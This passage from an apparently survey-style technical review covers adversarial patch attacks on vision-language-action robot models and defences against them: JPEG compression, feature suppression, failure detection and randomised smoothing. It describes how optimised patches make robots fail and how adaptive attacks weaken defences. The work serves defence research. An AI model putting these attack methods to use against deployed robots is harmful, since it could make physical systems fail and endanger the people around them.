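JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rounds off their fine detail, which can spoil the precise pattern of an optimised patch. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested this simple defence against a strong attack on flow-matching models.

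DRIFT places a patch over the gripper in the wrist-camera image. It optimises the patch to change the direction of π0's first flow-matching step as much as possible, and the error carries into the other nine steps. A patch covering 2 percent of the wrist image ruined 99.8 percent of the rollouts that π0 would otherwise have completed, compared with 3.7 percent for a random patch. The attack needed a larger patch against π0.5 but succeeded almost as often. The attacked robot typically closed its gripper a few steps into the rollout, long before it reached the object.

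Targeting the first three steps together lowered the attack's success to 77.5 percent. The patch changes needed to disrupt different steps partly conflict, so combining them weakens the attack. A defence can therefore look strong only because the attack's objective is a poor fit for the model. For example, UADA, which targets the final action, caused only 13.2 percent of π0's rollouts to fail with a patch of the same size.

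With JPEG compression at a quality of 75 or above, the DRIFT attack still caused 75 to 100 percent of otherwise successful rollouts to fail on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. At a quality of 50 or below, this failure rate dropped to between 0 and 12 percent on those two suites and LIBERO-Goal, but was still 16 to 21 percent on LIBERO-Long. With compression and no attack, the success rate was as low as 71 percent at some settings, at least 16 points below the lowest rate for any suite without compression.

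Tae and Lee then included JPEG compression in the patch's optimisation. At quality 50, the attack's success rate rose from 2 to 28.7 percent. The comparison probably leaves out LIBERO-Long, where the original attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. JPEG compression still provided considerable protection, but it had looked almost perfect when the attack wasn't adapted to it. A more thorough adaptive attack might succeed more often.

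The benefit also depends on the patch. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) note that JPEG compression and blur gave only limited protection against the patches that Wang, Han and colleagues optimised on the opening part of a run.

### Suppressing a patch inside the model

The defence in *Detect and Suppress* leaves the image alone and changes the model's internal features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses those features as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Horiba and colleagues switched a UADA patch on and off and looked for a direction whose strength changed with it. They also trained a linear probe to detect the patch. When the probe raises an alarm, the system changes each list of features h to

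h′ = h − λzd

where d is the direction linked to the patch, z is its strength and λ sets how much to remove.

The probe detected the patch in 82 to 85 percent of cases where it was present, with false alarms in less than 1 percent of the others. But suppressing the direction helped only a little. When the patch appeared ten times during a rollout, π0.5's success on LIBERO-Long rose from 26.0 to 32.4 percent, still far below its clean rate of 54.4 percent. The gains in the other three comparisons were between 1.0 and 2.4 points and could be due to chance.

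Better detection probably wouldn't solve the problem. When Horiba and colleagues gave the system the exact times the patch was present, success in the same test was 29.2 percent. Removing one direction evidently doesn't repair most of the damage. The joint-angle detector, which blocks the patch's tiles altogether, restored far more of OpenVLA's success.

Suppression also has to be off when the patch is absent, because leaving it on all the time lowered π0.5's clean success from 54.4 to 35.2 percent. When the probe controlled suppression, clean success was 54.6 percent for π0.5 but fell from 41.4 to 36.6 percent for SmolVLA. The study didn't test unseen attacks or an attacker who tries to evade the probe.

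### Disagreement between altered copies

A detector can also warn that the robot is likely to fail without identifying the cause. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compare a model's actions with those of four slightly altered copies. Each copy replaces some of the model's weight tables W with

W′ = W + (σ/√n)ABᵀ

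Here A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, n is the number of inputs to that layer, and σ controls the size of the change. All five versions receive the same image and the same random starting noise. The robot carries out the original model's actions, and an alarm goes off if the disagreement between versions over several predictions exceeds a threshold set from successful runs under normal conditions.

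If the training data strongly determine what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should have little effect on the model's actions. A large change in the actions suggests that the situation is unlike those in the training data. Comparing actions from different random seeds does not measure this, because the actions may differ even in a familiar situation if there are several good ways to reach an object.

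In *LIBERO-PRO*'s tests with moved objects, the method predicted π0.5's failures with an AUC of 0.96 on LIBERO-Spatial, 0.89 on LIBERO-Goal and 0.64 on LIBERO-Object. Comparing random seeds gave AUCs of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.48, respectively. The method doesn't alter the robot's actions, but it requires five predictions instead of one, and a false alarm could interrupt a task that was going well.

These tests changed the scene rather than the image quality, and no attacker tried to evade the alarm. An optimised perturbation might make all five versions agree on the wrong action, because they share most of their weights.

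### What can randomised smoothing guarantee?

None of the defences above guarantees that an untested perturbation will be harmless. Randomised smoothing can give such a guarantee for a single prediction. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the model on each noisy version and uses the most common answer. If this answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

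R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For p = 0.99, that number is 2.33. The guarantee works because a perturbation much shorter than σ hardly changes which noisy images the model is likely to receive.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 64 steps out of 255. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed limit R is 0.58. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, more than ten times that limit. If a perturbation is spread evenly over the image, the guarantee covers changes of less than half a step per value. Even with p = 0.9999, covering a length of 6.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, which would hide the scene. Estimating such high probabilities also takes thousands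 of model runs for every image.

The guarantee suits discrete answers, such as the label "mug" or one of OpenVLA's 256 bins, but it treats neighbouring bins as different answers. If noise splits the predictions 40, 35 and 25 percent between three adjacent bins, no bin has a majority and the formula gives no guarantee, although the three movements are almost identical. An OpenVLA action also consists of seven such choices, and each depends on the ones before it.

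For continuous actions, a related method takes the median of the predictions. It guarantees that a perturbation of length σ will leave the median between the original predictions' 16th and 84th percentiles. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the task. If it is 3 cm wide and the gripper has 1 cm of clearance, the guarantee doesn't rule out a miss.

In closed loop, a guarantee for one image doesn't cover the next. Even if the guarantee limits each shift to 1 mm, uncorrected shifts in the same direction can add up to 10 cm over 100 steps, as calculated earlier. The later images then show scenes that the original guarantee didn't cover.

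Discrete actions avoid this problem only if every one stays the same. If each prediction independently has a 99 percent chance of meeting the conditions for a guarantee, all 200 predictions in a rollout will meet them only 13 percent of the time. Researchers could instead apply smoothing to the success of the whole rollout, but the length limit would then have to cover the perturbations in all its images together. If each of 200 images has a perturbation of length 6.1, the combined length is about 86.

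### Protecting perception or action

Encoder retraining, StableVLA, image restoration, JPEG compression and *Detect and Suppress* are all meant to protect the image or the features the model computes from it. Both RobustVLA methods are meant to keep the action stable, and the altered copies are used to check whether it is stable. The results don't clearly favour either approach, because the studies used different models, perturbations and tests.

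Guo and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They trained versions of π0 with only part of their method, and the table gives the average success rates in percent.

| Training | Six image perturbations | Five action perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0 | 62.6 | 44.5 |
| Action noise only | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| Input perturbations only | 87.0 | 48.5 |
| Both | 90.0 | 53.3 |

Training with noisy actions didn't make the model more robust to perturbed images on average, so a defence against image changes apparently needs to train on them. But this isn't evidence for protecting perception specifically, because the training with perturbed inputs still taught the model to produce the correct action and set no target for its features.

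Encoder retraining aimed to keep features stable. It worked less well against UADA, which directly targets the action, than against EDPA, which distorts features, possibly because the encoder was trained on EDPA patches. It worked slightly better against UPA than against EDPA, even though UPA also targets the robot's movement. One way to compare the two training goals directly would be to train the same model twice on the same perturbed images, once to keep its features stable and once to keep its actions stable, and then run an adaptive attack on both versions.
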